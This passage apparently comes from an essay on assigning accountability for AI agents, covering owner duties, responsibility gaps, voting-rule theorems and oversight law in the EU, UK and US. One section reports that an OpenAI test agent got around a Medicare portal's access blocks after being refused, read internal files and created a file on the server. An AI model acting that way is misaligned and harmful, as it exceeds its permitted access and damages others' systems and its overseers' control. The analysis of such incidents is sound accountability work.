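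Baum and colleagues, like Kiener, hold that several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, here the owner and the provider. Under strict moral answerability, an owner who wrote reasonable instructions and inspected carefully owes only an explanation, but careless instructions or skipped inspections can justify blame.

Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. They say it would need further work to cover owners who share oversight, agents that negotiate with one another, or an owner that is an institution. They also acknowledge that an employer's policies may restrict what an owner can write. This is a serious limit for role charts, because a manager who becomes an agent's owner often takes over a system that other people chose, with permissions other people set.

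### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked it to research public medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the website, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

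According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the agent from certain information and the agent found a way around the blocks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

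| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
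| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learn of the breach |

What OpenAI knew changed over these three months, so the knowledge test gives different results for different dates.

As far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI knew on 19 June that the agent had broken in. Whether someone should have foreseen it depends on what the people who approved the test knew about agents getting around refusals. Their earlier decision to let an agent without the usual safeguards use the live internet is also worth examining. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, too late to serve as a warning for the June test. Earlier internal results might have been a warning, but anyone testing accountability would need to see them.

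For the next 54 days the evidence was in OpenAI's records, but nobody found it. The company's security team reviewed billions of agent runs, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data. This suggests that the company kept records it could not easily search. An alarm for any agent that gets into a site after being refused would probably have required much less searching. OpenAI also had a strong reason to look. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed it.

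People at OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August at the latest, but the company waited another 29 days to send a warning. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a fair concern, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and an early report may be wrong about what was taken. But a short warning would not have required a complete account, and Kwon later said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The case for blame is stronger for the delay than for the break-in, because during the delay the company knew about the breach and could have sent an email.

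This still does not identify a person who deserves blame. The timeline attributes the August record to a security team, and a company can hold information that the agent's owner has never received. A tester would need to find out when the owner learned of the breach and whether the owner could contact the agency without someone else's approval. The same applies to Services Australia, whose staff could not act on an email they had not opened.

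On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, says the government did not publish the review's findings, so any conclusions about fault remain private. Under the recommendation on reporting, the government need only "consider" making it mandatory and time-limited. Albanese plans to go further by including a reporting duty in legislation next year, along with a new regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government will also consider an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to developers who did not take reasonable measures, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

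Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His comparison with a gun is reasonable for anyone who starts a similar test now, because the danger is publicly known. Applied to June, it would hold people responsible for knowing what their role required even if they had no way to learn it, which is too strict a standard for blame.

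It is also unclear which of the four failures occurred. It was a specification failure if nobody had told the agent to stop when a website refused access, or a compliance failure if the agent had that instruction and did not follow it. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" fits either. OpenAI was both the provider and the user, so the company answers in both cases, but different people inside it would have to explain what went wrong.

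### Whether setting the instructions discharges the duty

Baum and colleagues claim that setting, inspecting and revising an agent's instructions is how its owner meets their duty, not just an aid to meeting it. They argue that people's roles give them a duty to guard against the harms their activities may cause. The instructions set out the reasons that come with the owner's role. When the activity is running an agent, they say, guarding against harm consists in writing and maintaining those instructions, so the role requires nothing further of the owner.

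If the head of the research group might be to blame, the tests for control and knowledge can therefore apply to what she wrote, how often she inspected and whether she changed anything, because she controlled those choices. It makes little sense to ask whether she controlled one refusal among hundreds.

The claim that nothing further is required is harder to accept. If she discovers that a student has gone a month without supervision, revising the instructions helps the next student, but this one still needs a meeting. Likewise, if OpenAI had rewritten every agent's instructions on 12 August, the hole in the Medicare portal would still have been open to anyone else who found it.

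Baum and colleagues could reply that repair and notification belong to answering for a harm after it happens, which they treat separately. That reply works for an apology but less well for a warning, which prevents further harm. They could also reply that the instructions can include a promise to warn people, since they hold that the instructions bind the owner as well as the agent. But the owner would still have to send the warning to meet that duty. Setting and revising instructions seems to be a large part of an owner's duty, but not all of it.

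Baum and colleagues exclude owners who merely go through the motions, and they worry that documented instructions, inspection records and lists of revisions could create an illusion of control. They think their demands make the illusion easier to identify but cannot prevent it. To check for it, the tester can delete one instruction in a copy of the system and rerun old cases that the instruction should affect. If nothing changes, the instruction may have no effect. The tester can also add a harmful pattern to a copy of the record and see whether the owner notices it or signs off without really inspecting the record. In the invented office, the pattern could be a month in which the agent closes three times as many files from one postcode as from any other.

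### When to wait

Baum and colleagues think the evidence on working agents suggests that current systems do not meet their three demands in any substantial sense. They conclude that organizations should defer deploying high-risk agents if effective oversight needs instructions set in advance and the systems cannot yet respond to those instructions properly.

The principle is sound for actions that do serious harm before anyone can notice. The evidence that today's systems fail is weaker, because a study in which people try to make agents fail shows what can go wrong but not how often. Waiting also has drawbacks, since officers who chase documents by hand may also close the files of people in hospital. An organization can often reduce what the agent does instead of abandoning it. The invented office could let the agent send reminders and leave every closure to an officer. That would mean reading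 140 files a month, or about 45 minutes a day.

The decision to wait should cover any run in which an agent can reach other people's systems, whether or not the organization calls it deployment. A rule about deployment would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was only testing the agent.

### What an agent's owner needs

These requirements follow from the three demands and from what went wrong in the Medicare case.

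| The owner must know | The owner must be able to | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach and do | Remove a permission or stop the agent | A forbidden action attempted in a safe copy; a timed stop |
| Whom a pattern of small actions could harm | Compare results for those people with results for others | A comparison the owner runs without help |
| How this agent and similar ones have failed | Add an escalation trigger, with staff to handle it | Incident reports the owner has read; the number of cases referred each day |
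| Whether the last revision took effect | Have a failed revision corrected, or suspend the task | Old cases rerun before and after the change |
| That an incident has happened, soon after anyone else in the organization finds out | Warn the people affected without waiting for a full investigation | A practice incident, with the time of each message |

The owner also needs time for all this. Baum and colleagues say organizations should treat that time as non-negotiable, so the tester should check whether hours are set aside for it in the owner's working week.

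In the invented office, the claims manager receives monthly totals and cannot change the model. The totals would show 140 closed files but not that claimants in hospital were five times as likely to lose out, and the manager could not stop the agent even if they found out. The manager can fairly agree to explain the agent's work to claimants once they can get its records. Blaming them for the closures would be unfair unless they had turned down a chance to get the comparison between claimants in hospital and the rest, or the power to act on it.

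## Read the chart as a whole

Each test so far starts from one person or one system. A chart can also fail when one person knows about a problem, another has the power to fix it, and neither can reach the other in time. Every row can then have a name in it even though nobody meets both conditions for blame.

### A full chart with nobody to blame

Suppose the vendor for the invented claims office releases a model update that misreads dates on scanned forms, adding 25 wrong denial recommendations a day. The officers catch 4, the same 16% as in the planted-error test, so 21 more valid claims are denied each day. The vendor's lead engineer notices the fault on the first day. Her employer does not let engineers contact clients, so she puts it in the vendor's monthly report, which reaches the office's compliance officer at the end of the 20th working day. The compliance officer forwards it the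 next morning to the model owner, who restores the old version before work on that day's claims begins. By then, 420 people have wrongly been denied.

| Row on the invented chart | Accountable | Could have stopped the wrong denials | Knew about the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | Vendor's lead engineer | No, she cannot change the version the office uses | From day 1 |
| Model versions and settings | Model owner | Yes, within an hour | From day 21 |
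| Decisions on claims | Claims manager | Only denials that they reopen | No |
| Number of officers | Operations director | Partly, after weeks of hiring | No |
| Reports to the regulator | Compliance officer | No, but could warn the model owner | From the end of day 20 |

The chart follows the rule of one A per row, but nobody on it had both the knowledge and the power until the harm was done.

Perhaps no one is to blame for the earlier choices behind the delay either. A monthly report made sense when the vendor updated the model once a year. One manager at the vendor later sped up the updates while another ran the client reports, and neither knew what the other was doing. An investigator might find that one of them should have asked, but everyone may have acted sensibly on what they knew.

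### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. Porter and colleagues explain that when many people contribute to a result, it becomes extremely difficult to trace responsibility to individuals accurately or fairly. They think AI makes the problem worse, since designers, suppliers, managers and users all influence what a system does. An investigator may be sure that several people deserve some blame and still be unable to work out how much each deserves.

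Complete records would not help in a responsibility gap, because nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. In a passage quoted in Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argued that for a growing class of machine actions "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought such a weapon could be autonomous enough to excuse its programmers and commanders, who could neither predict nor control what it did, but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. Heather Roff accepts that careless programmers may be partly responsible for failing in their duty of care, but thinks they would also need some knowledge that the wrongful act would occur.

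Matthias and Sparrow attribute the responsibility gap to the machine. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) points out that researchers also use the term when the design of a group decision leaves no single person accountable, even if no machine is involved. The 420 denials are mostly of this second kind. The faulty model's behavior was not mysterious, and a phone call from the engineer to the model owner would have given one person both the knowledge and the power to act.

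Better logs help with the problem of many hands, but a responsibility gap closes only if the organization changes who knows, who can act, or how quickly those two groups can communicate.

### Four gaps and four faults on a chart

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four connected responsibility gaps rather than one, and that these have technical, organizational and other causes. Each gap can correspond to a different fault on a role chart.

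| Gap | What is missing | Fault on the invented chart |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a harm that seems to call for it | The A for model accuracy and the A for model versions belong to people who cannot contact each other |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to those affected what they did and why | Officers decide claims, but no row gives them access to the reasons behind a recommendation |
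| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's decisions to citizens | The office also runs a flood-relief scheme for the government, and nobody has the job of explaining its denials to parliament |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Every row concerns a decision or a report, and none concerns looking for wrong denials that nobody has complained about |

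These faults need to be corrected separately, because fixing one can leave the others in place. Even if the office finds a manager who deserves blame for the monthly reports, the officers still cannot tell a claimant why the system recommended denial. Active responsibility looks like the best place to start, since it concerns harm that has not yet happened. Someone whose job includes sampling denials would probably have noticed the faulty dates within days. That person would then have known enough to be blamed for staying silent, so closing the active responsibility gap also tends to close the culpability gap.

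### Skeptics about responsibility gaps

Some philosophers doubt that AI creates gaps at all. Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Oimann and Tollon summarize, points out that a commander who cannot control whether an autonomous weapon causes a particular harm still controls the risk of that harm. In the invented office, the operations director who cut the number of officers likewise controlled a risk. Porter and colleagues mention a similar view, that gaps arise only in the minority of cases where a system behaves in ways nobody foresaw. Even then, the people who chose to deploy it accepted that risk. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether they showed the people exposed to it the regard that could reasonably be expected.

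These arguments show that many supposed gaps are not real, and a tester should try them before declaring a gap. They work less well when control over the risk is divided. The vendor's two managers each controlled part of what made the delay dangerous, and neither knew about the other part.

Other skeptics disagree with believers in gaps about what responsibility is. Most believers assume that someone must first be responsible, with the right capacities and enough control, before others may hold them responsible. Since Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, many philosophers have argued the reverse, that our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon place Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh in this group. On this view, AI may complicate responsibility without creating a permanent gap, because our practices can adapt to new technology.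 Oimann and Tollon found no author who both held this view and believed in gaps. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023), which also works within Strawson's framework, concludes that AI systems do not undermine the way we ascribe responsibility, because it is appropriate not to treat them as targets of resentment.

One objection is that practices can be wrong. Small children would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. Defenders reply that a reaction must be fitting as well as common. They need that reply for role charts too, because the bank experiments suggest that observers assign a person more responsibility simply for having an AI teammate. A widespread urge to blame the claims manager is therefore weak evidence that the manager deserves blame.

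A third view accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible and sees no great problem in that, because such cases are accidents. John Danaher calls it a retribution gap when people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Steven Kraaijeveld answers that the desire to punish does not justify the punishment. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics holds that responsibility for decisions based on AI should "always" be attributable to people according to their role. Porter and colleagues object that a system can cause harm without any of those people having done something wrong.

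It seems right that an organization can accept having no one to blame. The 420 claimants need their money, an explanation and some assurance that the fault is gone, and the organization can provide all of these without finding a culprit. A culpability gap does damage when it keeps claimants from getting these things, when it means that nobody had a reason to prevent the harm, or when managers arranged it to protect themselves.

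### A committee in which nobody is responsible

Naumov and Tao study gaps that come entirely from the rules for making a decision. They count a person as responsible for a result if, at some point in the process, that person had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different result whatever everyone else did. This is a strict version of the ability to do otherwise. A process has a gap if it can end in a result for which nobody is responsible in this sense.

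Suppose Amir, Beth and Carl hear appeals in the invented office. They vote by secret ballot, and the majority decides whether to pay or deny. Amir cannot guarantee payment, because Beth and Carl may both vote to deny. He cannot guarantee denial either, because they may both vote to pay. The same is true of Beth and Carl, so no member is responsible for the panel's decision, whatever it is.

If we add a manager who can either decide an appeal personally or send it to the panel, the manager is responsible for every result, including those the panel votes for, because the manager could have guaranteed payment or denial at the start. Naumov and Tao give the example of a dean with a three-member academic committee, and they remark that administrators often prefer to delegate unpopular decisions. Under their definition, delegating does not free the dean from responsibility.

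They call someone a dictator at a given point if that person can guarantee either result from there on. An elected dictatorship is a process in which, however events unfold, somebody is a dictator at some point, though not necessarily the same person each time. Their central theorem is that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, a process has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

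One half of the theorem is easy to see. If someone could have guaranteed either result, they could have guaranteed the one that did not happen, so they are responsible.

For the other half, suppose a process has no gaps, and consider the first point at which anyone can guarantee anything. Say Dana can guarantee payment there but not denial.

1. If Dana keeps aiming for payment, the process can run to the end without her ever gaining the power to guarantee denial.
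2. Nobody else can guarantee denial on the way, because two people cannot hold guarantees of opposite results at the same moment.
3. Nobody could guarantee denial earlier, because nobody could guarantee anything earlier.
4. So the claim is paid and nobody could ever have guaranteed a denial. That is a gap, which contradicts the assumption.

Dana must therefore have been able to guarantee both results, which makes her a dictator at that point.

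Naumov and Tao also analyze the two-person rule for launching American nuclear missiles, under which two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart after the president gives the order. If the missiles are launched, the president and both officers are responsible because any of them could have prevented it, but if they aren't, nobody is responsible because nobody could have guaranteed a launch alone. Offices create the same asymmetry when they require two signatures for a large payment. Both signers are responsible for an improper payment, but no individual is responsible when a valid claim goes unpaid.

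The definition is too strict to settle who deserves blame. If the panel denies a claim by two votes to one, either member of the majority could have changed the result by voting the other way, given how the others voted. It would be odd to excuse them both because neither could guarantee the result in advance. After a unanimous vote, changing one vote would not have changed the result, so on this looser test the gap remains only in unanimous decisions. Even then, each member may still be to blame for a careless or spiteful vote, like the officer with the broken override button.

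### What the theorem implies for one name per row

The result appears to support the rule of one A per row, because a single person with full power to decide closes the gap. A theorem in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) appears to strengthen the case. The paper examines the opposite fault, in which two or more people are responsible for the same outcome and can blame each other. For example, when the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, either could have made it law. When people act in turn and know what the others have done, a process that never shares responsibility in this way must also be an elected dictatorship, and with only two people, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

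But writing a letter on a chart gives nobody the power to decide. If the chair of the appeals panel is given the A but still has one vote in three, the chair is no more responsible for the result than before. To close the gap, the office would have to let the chair overrule the panel, and would then lose the panel's protection against one person's bad judgment. The theorem does not show that this change is worthwhile. Naumov and Tao conclude that anyone who wants neither gaps nor dictators has to consider other forms of responsibility.

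A process can also pass the theorem's test too easily. For an ordinary claim, the officer acts last and can either pay or deny, as long as her buttons work. She is a dictator at that point, so under the theorem there is no gap and she is responsible for every wrong denial. This result reproduces the moral crumple zone, because the theorem takes account only of control.

Naumov and Tao add a knowledge requirement, which they motivate with an example about drawing straws. Alice holds a short and a long straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. The other straw would have given the other result, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for not picking it, so they require that a person know which strategy would have worked. An officer with no time to open the file is in Bob's position, because she cannot tell which of two buttons is right. With this requirement, the equivalence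 no longer holds. A process has no gap if somebody always gets the chance to knowingly bring about either result, but some processes without gaps don't offer that chance. Every process without gaps does give somebody the power to bring about either result and the knowledge of how to bring about at least one.

The theorem also fails once there are more than two possible results. If a manager may rule out one of three results (full payment, part payment or denial) and a colleague chooses between the remaining two, the manager could always have prevented the result but could never have dictated it. Many real decisions have this form, so giving one person complete power is not the only way to avoid a gap.

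*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) develops one of the alternatives, asking who is responsible for letting a gap arise. In its example, factories dump a pollutant. If one factory had refrained, another that still dumped the pollutant would have been clearly responsible for the result, so the first is responsible for the gap. In the invented office, the same question points to whoever wrote the panel's voting rules rather than to its members.

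### Rows that are too vague to test

Vague entries may also hide a gap in a chart. Porter and colleagues break the sentence "A is responsible for O" into its parts. The actor (A) can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The responsibility can be any of their four kinds (causal, role, liability or moral), and a role can carry a task, a moral duty or a legal duty. The occurrence (O) can be a decision, an action or an omission, by a system or by people, or a consequence of any of these. They hold that some combinations are impossible, since an AI system can have a task but no duty, and can cause harm but cannot be liable or morally responsible for it.

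| Entry on the invented chart | Actor | Responsibility | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor accountable for model quality | An institution, with no person named | Unclear | None, because quality is not an event |
| AI system responsible for first review | A system | A task only | Recommendations, for which nobody answers |
| Claims manager accountable for fair outcomes | A person | Unclear whether to explain or to take blame | Consequences of decisions by at least four other people |
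| Compliance officer informed of model faults | A person | None | None, so nobody answers if a warning goes no further |
| Model owner accountable for choosing the denial threshold | A person | A duty | A decision |

Only the last entry is ready for the control and knowledge tests. An investigator could not tell from the others what the person was supposed to do. Porter and colleagues note that the more generally one describes an occurrence, the harder it is to find anyone responsible for it, and they give "the safety of the AI-enabled system" as an example. Omissions are the easiest to miss because organizations usually write charts about what people do. It helps to ask, for each row, who is accountable if the action doesn't happen.

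Porter and colleagues also say that a reasonable role is clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. Conflicts often arise between duties in different rows. If the model owner is accountable both for releasing updates on time and for checking them, the two A's conflict when a fault is found late. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three-part sentence to model roles together with their tasks and resources, and applies it to a system that predicts which other illnesses people with diabetes may develop. A role that needs a resource nobody has supplied is a likely place for a hidden gap.

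It is easier to see how the chart's rows connect by starting from a harm. Porter and colleagues work backward from a fictional collision. A crewless ship loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous mode, then fails to recognize another vessel because of salt on its cameras. They first record who and what helped cause the collision, then add roles, liability and moral responsibility. The remote operator's role was to steer the ship clear, but the operator could not send a signal and so does not seem blameworthy for failing to do so. The people who neglected the cameras, however, could have foreseen the danger.

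### Three checks on the whole chart

**Does anyone meet both conditions?** The tester picks a few serious harms, such as one wrong denial or a run of them after an update, and tests everyone on the chart for control and knowledge on the same date. The date matters because the model owner in the invented office passes both tests on day 21 but only one on day 1. It is a mistake to combine the engineer's knowledge with the model owner's power and conclude that the team passes. If nobody passes, the tester examines earlier choices, including the choice of reporting route, before concluding that there is a responsibility gap. The search should include people missing from the chart, since a purchasing manager may have decided more than anyone on it.

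**Can those who know reach those who can act?** The best evidence is a timed drill. The tester asks the vendor's engineer to report a harmless, made-up fault and records when somebody who can suspend the model has read and understood it. At 21 wrong denials a day, 21 claims are wrongly denied if the warning takes one day, and 420 if it waits for the monthly report. The model owner should also be able to use the same route to ask the engineer a question. A list of contacts is poor evidence, because the person on it may be on leave or may need a director's approval to act. A warning will also get through faster in a drill that everyone expects than it would in practice.

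**Does a collective body need to be named?** If people decide by vote or joint signature, an individual name in the A column is inaccurate unless that person can overrule the others. The chart should then name the panel and a person with a duty to explain its decisions, who takes no blame for how others voted. The tester needs the voting rules, the minutes and the names of those who can bypass the panel. If a manager can decide any appeal alone and sends only the unpopular ones to the panel, the row should include the manager's name.

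Naming a body has drawbacks. *Higher-Order Responsibility* objects that group responsibility spreads responsibility out again, and Porter and colleagues think an institution's moral agency comes down to that of its members. So the entry should not end the search for individuals who voted carelessly or withheld information. For the 420 denials, even the office as a whole lacked the knowledge until day 20, because the engineer worked for another company. The office can still owe the claimants an explanation and their money, since it, not the vendor, promised to pay valid claims.

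## Compare the tests with what the law asks of a named person

Courts and regulators have their own conditions for holding someone to account. Some legal rules require control over what happened, some require knowledge, and some require both. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having had either. The rules on AI and personal data are mostly instructions to organizations about what the people who supervise a system need. The rules on senior managers, company officers and military commanders determine when one person may be punished for what other people did.

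### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that build AI systems, which it calls providers, and on organizations that use them, which it calls deployers. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people assigned to this must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

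- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

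Together the two articles require power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues match the last two abilities on Article 14(4)'s list to causal power and self-control, and the first and third to epistemic access. They also note that Article 14(4) doesn't mention the system's input. In the invented claims office, the input is the photograph on which the AI misread a date. A provider could therefore meet every item on the list while showing officers only the recommendation. Neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" could plausibly include the eight minutes it takes to read a file, but a court would have to decide that.

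The Act also does not specify how good an overseer must be at catching errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. A checklist would record that an override button exists. The planted-error test, in which the officers caught 8 of 50 errors, is closer to an empirical evaluation.

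Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies.

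The amended text also exempts systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterward, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that installs a recruitment system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never come under Articles 14 and 26. The amendment also weakened Article 4, which concerns only knowledge. The article used to require organizations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now requires them to take measures that support it.

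For insurance, Annex III covers only AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health policies, so the invented office's roof-damage claims would fall outside it even if the office were in the EU. The flood-relief scheme the office runs for the government might fall inside, because the annex includes systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits.

Where the articles do apply, the provider or the deployer pays the fines. Article 26(2) therefore gives an overseer a reason to insist on training and authority without itself exposing them to a penalty.

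### Meaningful human involvement in automated decisions

The reviewer's role matters in data protection law for a different reason, because it helps determine whether a decision counts as automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation does not define "solely", but under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This test therefore also covers the reviewer's power and knowledge.

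The EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated scores and banks decided on the loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar position in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), though it says it is not interpreting the law. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants organizations to presume that the system is deciding by itself. It also warns against expertise without authority. When an algorithm set British school grades in 2020, the exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how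 the algorithm was applied.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new text defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

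What makes involvement meaningful is set out in draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
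- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The draft expects this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system does not count as human involvement.

On a normal day in the invented office, the five officers can properly read 175 of the 300 recommended denials. The other 125 would be solely automated decisions under this draft, although an officer clicks "confirm" on each. The 700 payments that officers click through would probably count too, since a significant decision includes one with any legal effect, good or bad. (The British rules for police, in the part of the Data Protection Act on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), define "solely" the same way but refer to adverse effects.) Reading all 1,000 files would take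 20 officers. The office could instead admit to claimants that most of its decisions are automated, and let them contest a decision and have a person look at it. British law now generally allows this. It would also make the chart more accurate, because the claims manager would no longer appear to vouch for 825 decisions that nobody had considered.

Health data complicates this option. A solely automated decision that uses it needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. A late claim with a hospital letter attached contains health data, so the office would be wise to have an officer read every such claim.

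The guidance is not final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, but the code is not expected to take effect before 2027. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organizations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently as one reason for the work.

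Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes a call for evidence, opened on 8 October, in which the ICO asks organizations to assess the whole chain of an AI agent's decisions. One human input somewhere in the chain will not necessarily be enough. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and set permissions. A tester would then know whom to ask, but the owner still has to be able to change those permissions.

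### Senior managers in British finance

The closest thing in law to a role chart is in British financial regulation. After the 2008 crisis, regulators struggled to hold bank executives to account for failures below them, partly because nobody could show who had been in charge of what. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms, addresses this problem. Anyone applying for a senior post needs a regulator's approval, and the application must include a statement of responsibilities setting out which parts of the business the person will manage. The firm must submit a new statement when those responsibilities change significantly.

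Being named in the statement is not enough for a penalty. Under the regime's duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

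Parliament originally planned to make bankers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. It dropped the idea in 2016, before regulators used it.

The statement settles the second point, and the dispute is usually about the third. The test covers control, because a step counts only if the manager could have taken it. It covers knowledge less directly. In its guidance, the Financial Conduct Authority considers what the manager knew or should have known, and whether they delegated to someone capable and then supervised that person. A manager who never asked for information can therefore fail the test because of what they would have learned by asking.

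The case of Carlos Abarca shows how this works with an outside supplier. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. Many customers lost access to their accounts, and some problems lasted for months. TSB had outsourced the work to SABIS, a company in the same Spanish banking group, and SABIS relied on many subcontractors. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined Abarca £81,620 under a conduct rule for senior managers that also requires reasonable steps. It found that he had not made sure TSB properly reassessed what SABIS could do, and that he had relied on the supplier's assurances about readiness without enough evidence.

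Abarca could have asked for better evidence, and anyone who read the assurances closely could see they were weak. The case didn't depend on him knowing that the platform would fail. This is close to the moral standard for an earlier choice that led to a foreseeable kind of harm. The vendor's 97% accuracy figure in the invented office is the same sort of assurance. If the office belonged to a large British insurer, the operations director would probably be the one questioned about relying on that figure, since a claims manager is usually too junior to need a statement of responsibilities.

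### Responsible corporate officers

American food and drug law can punish an executive for a violation he did not know about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The Court reasoned that Congress had placed the risk on "a person otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". The prosecution did not have to show that he knew about the bad shipments or had been careless.

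*United States v. Park* (1975) explained what a responsible relation is. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the government notified him by letter. Park asked the company's legal vice president, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. A second inspection also found rodents. Park testified that he could not have done anything more constructive than what was already being done, but the jury convicted him on five counts and he was fined $50 on each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that the government must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so.

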